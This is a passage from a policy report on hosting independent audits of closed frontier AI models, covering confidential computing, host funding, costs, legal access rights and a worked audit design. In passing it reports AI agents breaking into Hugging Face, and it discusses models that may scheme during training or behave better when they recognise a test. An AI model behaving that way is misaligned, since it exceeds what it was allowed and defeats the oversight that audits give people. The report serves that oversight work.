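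Scale is another limit. The model ran on one processor with 80 GB of memory, but a model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such processors, and the host would have to encrypt the connections between them too. The 2024 report on secure enclaves warns that even the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of a model. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to work across many machines, so the method may not yet be ready for a developer's largest model.

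They also speculate that if an advanced model tried to tamper with its own test, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. That doesn't follow from the system they describe, which records the hashes as it loads the software. They point out that an administrator who could log in could change the code after the machine had signed its report. A host testing a model for hacking skills would need separate monitoring during the run.

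### The 2024 trial with Anthropic

OpenMined had tried a similar method two years earlier with Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, in place of one of Anthropic's models. Both GPT-2 and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without risking any secrets.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
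| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Two private sets of prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft's | Google's |
| Graphics processor | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA H100 |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Evaluation code | Visible to the developer | Either side could hide parts |
| Published time | 28 minutes | None |

The later evaluation was a much harder test of trust because both sides could have lost something. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial had missed this central goal. But the earlier trial was better in one respect, because neither Anthropic nor the UK institute owned the cloud or verified the attestation. In the later evaluation, Google did both.

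In the 2024 run, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computer needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent, to move the files, run the test and return the results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say only that the run took under two hours. Neither figure includes the time each organisation spent getting permission to take part.

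Five rows of data and a public model are also about the easiest case possible. In 2026 Trask and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review, rather than computing speed, as the main obstacle. Standard contracts and pre-approved code would help with that much more than faster chips.

### Why the hardware still needs a host

Confidential computing does part of the host's job of protecting the asset. If it works, nobody at the host can read the weights or the test questions, so a dishonest employee has much less to steal. That could make a university more acceptable to a developer as a host. It wouldn't raise the university to SL4 by itself, because RAND treats confidential computing as an addition to guards, staff checks and output limits.

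The hardware can enforce a decision about who may run which test, but people still have to make it. The double-blind method requires the developer to approve the evaluator's code, and a developer could refuse code that looked likely to embarrass it. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the owner had been able to turn down any question. In one of them, outside researchers tested whether the video site Dailymotion's recommendations disproportionately promoted sexually suggestive videos. The researchers found that they did not, but Dailymotion reviewed the code before running it on its own data and could have refused to run it.

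Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security and trade secrets as conclusive excuses for keeping researchers out. That was premature in early 2025, when OpenMined had tried the method only with a public model. Since the Gemini evaluation, the conclusion is fair for small models and tests that use only questions and answers, but weaker for white-box access, because the evaluators did not study Gemini's activations. Beers and Toner also say that better technology won't persuade an unwilling company, and suggest that the law should require companies to accept important research. They cite a US bill that would have required social media companies to open their data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

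A neutral host could fill several of the gaps in the Gemini evaluation:

- It could rent the machine from a cloud company with no stake in the model, and keep control of the off switch.
- It could rebuild the software and check the attestation itself, so the evaluator wouldn't have to rely on the developer.
- It could employ a reviewer, bound to secrecy, to read the code that neither side wants to show the other.
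- It could refuse an objection to the evaluator's code unless the developer pointed to a specific secret that the code would expose.

The host would still need an egress limit, because confidential computing stops the operator from looking in but doesn't restrict how much an approved program sends out. If a reviewer missed a line of code that saved the weights, the limit would be the only remaining protection. With both measures in place, an evaluator's code could study activations inside the protected machine and release only a short result. Trask and Yesilyurt's team suggested using NNsight, the library behind NDIF, to let outsiders write such experiments without seeing the model's full design.

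Attestation can't show that the deposited model is the one the public uses, and keeping test questions secret also makes this harder to check. Evaluators can compare the deposited model with the public product by putting the same questions to both, but the developer can read any questions sent to the public product. The evaluators would have to set aside a batch of questions for the comparison and treat it as no longer secret.

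Disputes over results are another reason to involve a third party. In the Gemini evaluation, Google could not see the model's answers either. A developer that can't see the answers can't fix the faults they reveal or check whether the evaluator marked them fairly. The evaluator won't want to reveal the whole test to settle an argument about one score. A host could keep the questions and answers confidential and let an independent expert re-mark a random sample.

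## Paying for the host

A host has to pay for staff and machines even when nobody is using its data or models. If depositors and users don't cover those costs, a third party has to, and whoever supplies the money may gain some influence over the host. Margaret Levenstein, ICPSR's director, told its council in 2024 that the archive could not keep both depositing and using data free, according to ICPSR's *October 2024 Council Minutes* (2025).

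### How four hosts are funded

| Host | Main source of money | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Sponsored projects and member dues | $27.4 million in revenue, fiscal year 2024 |
| UK Data Service | One research-council grant | £37.5 million over six years |
| NORC's Data Enclave | Paying clients | None |
| NDIF | One NSF award | $9 million |

ICPSR has the widest mix of income. In the year to June 2024, sponsored projects brought in $20.0 million, or 73 per cent of its revenue, and dues from 823 member institutions brought in $4.7 million (ICPSR). The average member paid about $5,700, so losing any one of them would barely reduce ICPSR's revenue, and no single university has much power over it.

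The sponsors have more power. Some pay for a whole archive on one subject, which then depends on a single renewal. In 2024 the addiction archive secured new money after Congress passed a health budget and shortly before the archive's existing funding ran out, according to ICPSR's *April 2024 Minutes* (2025). If an archive like this closes, another can take over the files fairly easily, but someone still has to vet applicants and review results.

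The UK Data Service has one main funder, the Economic and Social Research Council, which has committed money until 2030 (UK Data Service). The grant averages £6.25 million a year and supports access to more than 9,000 datasets. *Essex secures major investment in social sciences* (University of Essex, 2023) describes the secure laboratory as a flagship of the work. The grant's six-year term is long enough to train reviewers and keep them. The council also pays for Understanding Society, a large household survey that the service distributes, so it has good reason to want the data used. But the service would have little other funding if the council did not renew the grant.

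NORC sells its enclave to clients including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, NSF and several state programmes, according to NORC's *Data Enclave One Pager SLDS*. NORC doesn't publish its prices, but one client, the Health Care Cost Institute (HCCI), a non-profit that holds insurance claims, has published what it charges researchers. Each additional seat in HCCI's enclave cost $10,000, according to its *2023 Pricing Onepager* (2023). The first transfer of a seat to another person was free, and after that a transfer cost $5,000. It isn't clear how much of this money reached NORC.

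NORC's client is often the data's owner. That causes little trouble when the owner is a statistical agency that wants people to use its data. If the client were an AI developer under audit, the host would depend for income on the company whose claims it was helping to test. Having many other clients would reduce the pressure to favor the developer, as long as the developer wasn't a much bigger client than the rest.

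NDIF does not charge its users. NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build it and also pays for the computers it runs on, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The service therefore costs more than the award. NSF funding keeps AI companies out of NDIF's finances, but it leaves both the team and the hardware dependent on one agency.

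### How the hosts fared during the federal funding cuts

None of the four hosts closed in 2025 or 2026, but ICPSR lost several grants. By June 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Institute of Museum and Library Services and NSF had terminated some of its funding, according to ICPSR's *June 2025 Minutes* (2025). Levenstein described the first of these losses as particularly painful, but she still expected a surplus of $1.6 million for the year.

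ICPSR could absorb the losses because it had more than 160 sponsored projects and about $10 million in reserves. That was enough to cover roughly four months of its total spending, though Levenstein wanted enough for at least six. NSF was cancelling grants to ICPSR, but it also awarded a new one that month. The new grant provided $1.75 million over two years to move ICPSR's archives to newer software, according to NSF's *Leveraging the Research Data Ecosystem for ICPSR's Comprehensive Data Archive*.

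Member dues offered limited protection, since universities were losing money too. Sweden decided to end its national membership after fiscal year 2026 because of budget cuts. ICPSR was negotiating with large institutions to keep them as members, and expected to collect about $4.9 million in dues, short of its $5.15 million goal. Its council approved a 3 per cent price rise for the following year.

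ICPSR's staff also downloaded more than 1,500 federal datasets that they thought the government might delete, and federal employees who expected their offices to close sent them more. ICPSR received more individual donations in six months than ever before, mostly because of DataLumos, its archive for government data.

Outsiders could not rescue a closed model this way because, while anyone with enough disk space can save a public dataset, they have no right to copy a developer's weights. A host for closed models should therefore keep enough money in reserve to pay its staff until they have finished the current tests and deleted or returned the weights.

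ICPSR stayed solvent but still faced political pressure. Levenstein told the council that pressure tied to federal funding was leading researchers to censor themselves and narrow their work. She also worried about datasets losing their questions on gender identity and sexuality. A funder can influence research in these ways without asking the host to change a result.

The threat grew in 2026. In April the Trump administration announced in its budget request that it intended to dismantle NSF's directorate for the social sciences, according to COSSA's *Volume 45 Issue 10* (2026). COSSA lobbies for social science funding, so it had a stake in the outcome. In June, COSSA's *Volume 45 Issue 11* (2026) also reported the removal of members of the board that oversees NSF and a large proposed cut to the agency's whole budget.

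Congress still had to approve those budget plans, and their effect on the hosts is hard to trace. In mid-2026, the newest council minutes on ICPSR's website were from June 2025. NDIF was running in mid-2026, but it isn't clear whether the cuts had affected its award. NORC still listed two federal agencies among its enclave projects. The UK Data Service's main grant doesn't come from the United States.

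### The researcher's bill at ICPSR's social media archive

Since 1 March 2026, researchers who use the Meta Content Library in ICPSR's enclave have had to pay SOMAR, the social media archive that runs it. New users pay $1,000 to start and $371 for each month of use. Existing users pay only the monthly charge. A new user's first full year costs:

$1,000 + (12 × $371) = $5,452

Computing in Meta's own environment is free.

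| Use | SOMAR's enclave | Meta's environment |
|---|---|---|
| One new user, four months | $2,484 | $0 |
| One existing user, a year | $4,452 | $0 |
| One new user, a year | $5,452 | $0 |
| Five new users, a year | $27,260 | $0 |

SOMAR's fees cover computing, storage, security and staff, and they aren't unreasonable for one person. At CHRR, a research centre at Ohio State University, a one-person enclave would cost $4,475 in its first year (CHRR's *Data Enclave Price Sheet* (2024)). But CHRR charges mainly for the enclave and little for each user, so a five-person enclave would cost only $5,175. The services differ, and CHRR charges extra for powerful computers, but SOMAR's pricing is still much less favourable to teams.

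A project's lead researcher chooses one environment for everyone (SOMAR), so the leader of a five-person team has to find $27,260 or accept Meta's offer. A professor with a large grant might pay, but a doctoral student without one probably can't.

Meta could therefore draw researchers back to its own machines without refusing an application or closing ICPSR's enclave. If enough of them moved, SOMAR would have fewer users to share its fixed costs and might have to raise the fee, which would drive more researchers away. There is no evidence that Meta set its price for this purpose. Neither side publishes the number of users in each environment, so outsiders can't tell whether researchers have started to move.

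A funder could remove the difference in price by paying SOMAR's fees for every approved researcher. Or Meta could pay SOMAR a fixed sum for each researcher, under a contract that barred Meta from cancelling over what those researchers published. An audit host would face the same competition and shouldn't charge evaluators, because a developer can always offer them free access through its own interface.

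### What a closed model would cost to host

Take a model with a trillion weights, which needs at least 15 of the larger processors. If each machine has eight, the host would need two machines, or 16 processors. The yearly cost is:

(processors × 8,760 hours × hourly price) + (staff × yearly cost per person)

Rental prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract. The middle estimate below assumes $3 per processor-hour, so a year of computing costs 16 processors × 8,760 hours × $3 = $420,480. The low and high estimates assume $2 and $6.

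AVERI's budget gives a rough guide to the cost of staff. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to support 14 people for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The full $13 million comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including AVERI's other expenses. A university would probably pay less, so the low estimate uses $200,000.

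| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Price per processor-hour | $2 | $3 | $6 |
| Computing | $0.28 million | $0.42 million | $1.68 million |
| Number of staff | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Cost per person | $200,000 | $464,000 | $464,000 |
| Staff | $1.20 million | $2.78 million | $13.92 million |
| Total | $1.5 million | $3.2 million | $15.6 million |

The six people are two administrators, two output reviewers, an engineer and someone to manage the contracts. Two reviewers may not be enough. ICPSR's staff carried out 439 disclosure reviews in apparently nine months, or about 11 a week, and a file of activations would take longer to check than a table. The high estimate doubles the processors to leave room for experiments with gradients. It also adds the two dozen security staff that RAND recommends at SL3. None of the estimates includes insurance, which could be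 expensive for an asset this valuable.

Staff account for nearly nine-tenths of the middle estimate, so cheaper computing would not lower the total much. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the institute's research had found federal computing to be seven times cheaper than commercial cloud credits under continuous use (Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023)). If that ratio still held, the computing bill would fall to about $60,000, but the total only from $3.2 million to $2.8 million.

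The host only needs to keep the model loaded during an audit. Running 16 processors for a four-week audit costs about $32,000 at $3 per processor per hour. Staff costs are harder to cut between audits, since a host can't hire trustworthy administrators for one month and dismiss them the next.

AVERI's framework for auditing AI developers puts the price of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest of its four levels and $1 million or more for the next, though with very high uncertainty. If a host with the middle budget ran ten four-week audits a year, one after another, each would have to contribute $320,000. That could double the price of the cheapest audit and would add about a third to a $1 million one. With only one audit a year, the host would cost far more than the audit.

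The lightest audits rely on black-box access, so an evaluator may not need a host unless the test questions are secret. The framework requires white-box access only from its third level up, where the estimated cost is several million dollars a year. An outside host is easiest to justify there, because the need for one is greatest and $320,000 is a smaller share of the cost.

### Who could pay without buying influence

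Developers could put money into a common fund and let an independent board spend it. The Health Effects Institute relies partly on industry money of this kind. But AI has few large developers, so if five paid equal shares, each could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. They should therefore commit for several years and pay in advance.

A compulsory levy would remove companies' threat to leave. Illinois's SB 315 already defines a suitable group of companies. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $500,000 from a company at that threshold. Seven such companies would cover the middle estimate, and larger ones would pay more. The levy would be difficult to pass into law, and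 legislators would also have to stop later governments from diverting the money.

Public grants can fund a host without the industry's cooperation, and the sums are small compared with other plans for public AI research, such as the $2.6 billion over six years that the NAIRR task force asked for in 2023. But ICPSR's experience in 2025 shows the risk of relying on annual appropriations or a grant that an agency can terminate. A six-year award like the UK Data Service's is a better model, preferably with a second source of income.

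Another option is for each developer to pay for its own audit while someone else chooses the auditor. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leading policy research at OpenAI, calls this "auditees can pay but not select". Medtronic's payment to Yale worked much like this, since Yale chose the reviewers. Someone else should also choose the host, or a developer could pick the most lenient one. The developer should pay before the work starts, so that it can't dispute the invoice after seeing the findings.

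The Illinois law seems to let the developer choose its auditor, because the developer commissions the audit. Even an honest auditor might then worry about losing next year's contract. Brundage points to financial auditing, where the client usually hires the auditor, as an example of what can go wrong.

AVERI avoids the problem by refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It took no payment for evaluating Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its money comes from foundations, investors and other donors, none of whom provides a majority. The donors include some current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Such people often own shares in those companies, so the policy doesn't exclude everyone with a financial interest in the results.

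It also lets AVERI accept credits for using developers' models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all supplied or offered them (MINT Research). The objection is that credits are worth money, so an evaluator that depends on them would have to cut its work or find cash if a developer withdrew them after a bad report.

Evaluators can reasonably defend accepting credits from AI companies. They can't test a closed model without some form of access, and it would be odd to make a charity pay the company for it. Credits also can't be used to pay salaries. But they are easier to defend when the evaluator uses them to test the company that gave them than when it uses them for general research, which makes them closer to a donation.

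FAR.AI, another non-profit that tests AI systems, does charge developers, so that it doesn't subsidise private companies, and gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Its concern about subsidies is a fair criticism of free audits, since AVERI's donors are in effect paying for a service to some of the world's richest companies. FAR.AI says it has strict safeguards for its independence, but a paying client can still hire a different tester.

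A host could avoid much of the argument over credits by making access a term of the deposit agreement. The developer would have to give evaluators enough access to its public product to compare it with the deposited model, and it couldn't reduce that access before they published. The host should also publish the value of that access alongside its other income.

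## Choosing a host for an audit of a frontier model

Evaluators should choose a host fairly late in planning an audit, after they have decided which of the developer's claims to check. The claim determines what access they need, which rules out some hosts. For example, evaluators can test whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks by sending it requests and reading the answers, but they may need its activations to test whether it recognises tests and behaves better during them. If the claim is about how the developer trained the model, a host that holds only the finished weights can't help much.

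### Fixing the claim

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. They are separate from RAND's security levels and from the three grades of access that Charnock and colleagues propose.

| Level | Length | Access to models | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers, written reasoning and output scores | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Anything the company hides |
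| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, with all safeguards removable | Careless testing and selective reporting | Undisclosed models and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus inspections of hardware and sites | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

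The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-2 would be practical by mid-year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if serious investment began soon.

From AAL-2 upwards, the audit increasingly covers the whole company. A developer runs many models at once, including internal versions with fewer restrictions, so auditors can assess the main product correctly and still miss a bigger risk elsewhere. A host can therefore provide only part of what an AAL-2 audit needs. The auditors also have to interview staff and read the company's records of its decisions and computing use, usually at the company.

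Auditors cannot check some claims with the final model alone. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to let outsiders examine training runs. Apollo thinks a model might begin scheming partway through training and that later training might hide the behaviour, so tests of the finished model would find nothing. To check for this, evaluators would need earlier versions of the model, its training data and a record of what the developer changed when it saw warning signs. The developer could deposit the earlier versions with a host, but it would still be the only source for the record.

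Evaluators should list the individual permissions they need, because people define terms like "black-box access" differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the scores behind each output as part of black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. A contract that promised only "black-box access" could lead to a dispute over whether it includes those scores.

### What the law requires

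The European Union and Illinois both have laws that give some outsiders access to a developer's models or records. Neither law specifies where the model should be hosted during an audit.

The current text of *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer has not supplied enough information to show that it complies with the Act, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can fine a developer that refuses access. It has been able to enforce the Act against developers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026.

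Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can also ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, set minimum speeds, and make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests. The developer may complain that an expert isn't independent, but it doesn't choose the expert. The regulation doesn't specify whether access to the weights means receiving a copy or using them where they are, so it permits an outside host without requiring one.

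Private evaluators have no such powers. They depend on the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise outside evaluators adequate access, including activations and gradients where appropriate, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. But a developer can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown a similar model to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

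The code's security rules require developers to keep a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the copies, limit how fast data can leave, and check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who might have access to the weights. A developer that deposited its model with a host would presumably have to hold that host to the same rules, so a new host could use them as a checklist.

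The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" to check that the developer has complied. A large part of compliance is following the developer's own published safety framework. The Act doesn't mention activations, and an auditor could conceivably complete the audit without running the model. Developers may make auditors work on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty for failing to have the audit done at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

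Under the Act, giving a third party a model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it. Depositing a model with a host therefore wouldn't by itself oblige the developer to publish the transparency report required for a new release.

### Comparing four hosts

The table compares the hosts as of December 2026. The speed estimates are rough and assume the parties have no contract yet.

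| | Developer | Encrypted commercial cloud | Academic or public host | Government laboratory or institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Questions and answers so far | Activations, but only on open-weight models so far | Mostly questions and answers, as far as the public knows |
| Secrecy of the tests | Depends on a promise, unless the machine is isolated | Strong | Good, if the host's staff are honest | Good against the developer, but officials may see them |
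| Proof that the model is the deployed one | Easiest to supply, but the developer supplies it | Evaluators must compare it with the public product | Evaluators must compare it with the public product | Evaluators must compare it with the public product |
| Security of the weights | No copy leaves the company | Extra copy, encrypted while in use | Extra copy, with weaker protection | Extra copy, very well protected at a classified site |
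| Capacity | Ample | One processor in the only real test | Limited and shared | Large, but other work competes for it |
| Speed | Days to weeks | Weeks | Months | Months, or longer with security clearances |

No host is best on every row. An evaluator should mark the rows that are essential to the claim, reject any host that fails one of them, and compare prices among the remaining hosts.

### The developer's own servers

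Letting evaluators examine the model's internals through an interface on the developer's servers answers the strongest security objection to outside access, because nobody has to guard a second copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting the remaining risks with accounts that expire automatically and logs of each evaluator's activity. Developers also object that deep access takes up their staff's time. Charnock and colleagues reply that standard terms would shorten negotiations and that one employee could coordinate the whole evaluation.

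The drawback is that the test questions are exposed to the developer, and the logs that protect the weights also record them. A promise not to store the questions helps, but evaluators don't control the machine, so they can't check whether the developer has kept that promise.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by working in the developer's building. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure evaluation environments, which protect the developer's secrets and prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored, company-issued devices. The paper compares this to mergers, in which a separate "clean team" examines confidential records without sharing them with colleagues who could exploit them.

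Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site work because it gives the fullest control over who can reach the weights, but they consider it unfeasible for now. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying. These are serious obstacles to international inspections, but they matter much less when an American evaluator visits an American company. Tlaie and Farrell accept voluntary visits in the meantime.

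One such visit took place in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published their report. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. On-site work is therefore practical, but the contract has to give investigators the right to pursue any question the evidence raises.

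### An encrypted commercial cloud

An encrypted cloud is the best choice when the developer won't release the weights and the evaluator won't reveal the questions. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered encrypted hardware the most promising way to protect both, but they didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of weights. The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has since shown that this hardware can run a commercial model, but only one small enough for a single processor.

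The method could probably provide activations as well as answers, but the developer would still have to approve the evaluators' program and could be slow to do so. A deadline for objections, such as three working days, would prevent the review from using up the time available for the audit.

### An academic or public host

A university could offer deep access and has no product to protect, but developers have little experience trusting one with a closed model. MINT Research reports that the team behind the Gemini evaluation knew of no developer that had given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to keep test questions secret.

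Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that using a third party is rarely practical. The third party must see trade secrets, understand in depth how developers train models, and have strong security, all of which is expensive. Often the two sides have no third party they both trust. The paper introduces a method that needs no third party, but the objection is fair, especially on cost.

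Several bodies could share the work of hosting an audit. A security firm could run the machine while a university reviews the results and an independent panel chooses the evaluators. The developer would then need to trust the university with much less. Splitting the work requires more contracts, though, and someone has to be responsible when the bodies disagree.

The Google-supported report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that lasts longer than it should. Universities could guard against forgotten accounts and careless mistakes fairly cheaply, but few could stop a determined state from stealing the model's weights.

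Developers may also worry that a host working for several of them will pass know-how between rivals. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about evaluators, who could share it unintentionally. A host can assign different staff to competing companies, although this would be difficult for a team of six.

The Illinois Act doesn't settle the problem of public-records requests to state universities. It exempts auditors' working papers held by the attorney general or the state's emergency agency, but doesn't mention papers held by a university.

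### A government laboratory or institute

Governments have the most experience testing closed models. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, has also shown that it can hold a developer's model weights.

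But official status doesn't guarantee good access. The UK institute was among the evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When testing is voluntary, a government institute has to accept roughly the access the developer offers. The European Commission can now demand more access, but only for its own evaluations.

A government host may also have different priorities from the public. In 2025 the US government refocused its centre on national security. The centre would be a natural host for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but a less obvious one for testing a claim that a chatbot doesn't make lonely users dependent on it.

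### Cryptographic proof instead of a host

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose replacing the third party with cryptographic proofs. The developer publishes hashes of its weights and training data, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor then sends a test as a program. The developer runs it on the hidden model and publishes the result, with a second proof that it ran the program correctly. Anyone can check the proofs, and they reveal nothing about the weights or data except the result.

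The method works on small models. The cheapest audit cost $10 for a recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. But in one test, proving a training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. A frontier model is vastly larger and trains on trillions of tokens, so proving its training with this method would be prohibitively expensive. The proofs also reveal the model's architecture.

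Even a much faster version would not suit every audit. The developer runs the program and so can read the test questions. Evaluators also have to define each test before they see any results, which makes unexpected findings hard to follow up.

Proofs might eventually be more useful for checking which model the public is using. A developer could attach a proof to a sample of its product's answers to show that those answers came from the same weights the evaluators tested.

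### A worked audit

Suppose a developer says that its newest model behaves the same whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. The evaluators have 20 working days. They have written 10,000 secret prompts of 1,000 tokens each. Half the prompts look like tests and half look like ordinary requests. The evaluators want activations from every layer to train one detector per layer to tell whether the model is treating a prompt as a test. They will then compare the model's behaviour when the detectors indicate a test with its behaviour when they don't.

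The prompts should come in pairs that contain the same request in different settings. Otherwise the detectors might only learn that tests tend to mention certain subjects.

The model has a trillion weights and, as in the earlier example of egress limits, 126 layers that produce about 4.13 MB of activations per token. The full set is:

10,000 prompts × 1,000 tokens × 4.13 MB = 41.3 TB

This is about 20 times the size of the weights. Saving activations for only the last token of each prompt would still produce 41.3 GB, twice what RAND's suggested limit would allow out in a year. The evaluators therefore have to analyse the activations where the model is hosted and take away only summary results, such as the accuracy of each of the 126 detectors.

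Computing time is not a serious constraint. A model performs roughly two calculations per weight for each token, or 2 × 10¹⁹ for all the prompts. If 16 processors each perform 400 trillion calculations a second, they need about 52 minutes. Writing the activations to disk at 1 GB per second takes longer, about 11 and a half hours. The researchers will spend most of the 20 days fixing code and interpreting results.

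The costs below cover hosting only, and leave out the evaluators' own pay. They assume $32,000 for 16 processors over four weeks. For the isolated machine and the cloud, they add three neutral staff for six weeks at the $464,000 a year estimated from AVERI's budget:

$32,000 + (3 × $464,000 × 6 ÷ 52) = about $193,000

| Host | Result | Hosting cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, ordinary interface | Fails: no activations | Very little |
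| Developer, interface with activations | Fails: the developer can read the prompts | Mostly the developer's staff time |
| Developer, isolated machine run by neutral staff | Suffices, with the conditions below | About $193,000 |
| Encrypted commercial cloud | Fails for now: nobody has shown the method on 16 linked processors | About $193,000, if it worked |
| Academic or public host | Fails for now: too little security, and NDIF's largest machine has about half the memory needed | $320,000, if the host does ten audits a year |
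| Government laboratory or institute | Fails for now: no public sign of access to activations, and publication may need official clearance | No published price |

The cheapest sufficient arrangement is therefore an isolated machine in the developer's building, with a neutral host's staff in charge of it for four weeks. The weights never leave the company. The developer and the host share custody. The host's staff control access to the machine, review the results and protect the right to publish.

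Several conditions make this different from simply visiting the developer:

- The host's engineer records a hash of the weights before any prompts arrive, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them.
- The machine has no network connection, and nobody enters the room unless both the host and the developer have someone present.
- The evaluators bring the prompts on an encrypted drive. At the end, the host and the developer destroy every drive from the machine together.
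- The developer may object to a result only by naming a secret on the agreed list. An independent reviewer decides within two days.

The evaluators could compare the isolated model with the public product by giving both 500 extra prompts that don't need to stay secret. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so they should first measure how often the isolated copy's answers to the same prompt differ. If its answers differ from the public product's much more often than that, the developer has to explain why. The cause may be a filter or a hidden instruction that the isolated copy lacks.

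This setup still requires some trust in the developer, which supplies the hardware and the software that runs the model. Either could contain something that secretly records the prompts. The host can inspect the software and bring its own drives, but it can't rule this out. That is acceptable at AAL-2, where auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, but it would not be enough for AAL-3. The test would be only one part of an AAL-2 audit, which takes months.

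| Working days | Work |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Sign contracts, approve the evaluators, and test the code on an open-weight model |
| 1–2 | Load the weights, record the hash and try some harmless prompts |
| 3–5 | Adapt the code to the model |
| 6–7 | Run the 10,000 prompts and save the activations |
| 8–14 | Train the detectors, check them and repeat failed runs |
| 15–16 | Compare the model with the public product |
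| 17–18 | Review the results before release |
| 19–20 | Let the developer correct factual errors, then destroy the drives |

This schedule has little slack. If the machine doesn't work until day 6, the evaluators lose most of the time they had for repeating failed runs. The 20 days should start when the model first answers a prompt correctly, regardless of the start date in the contract.

A different audit could need a different host. If the model fitted on one processor, the encrypted cloud would cost about the same or less and would protect the prompts better. Detailed questions about making biological weapons would still belong at a classified government site. An academic host becomes better value if evaluators want to use the same secret prompts on several developers' models for years, because they would otherwise have to set up a locked room at each company for every audit.
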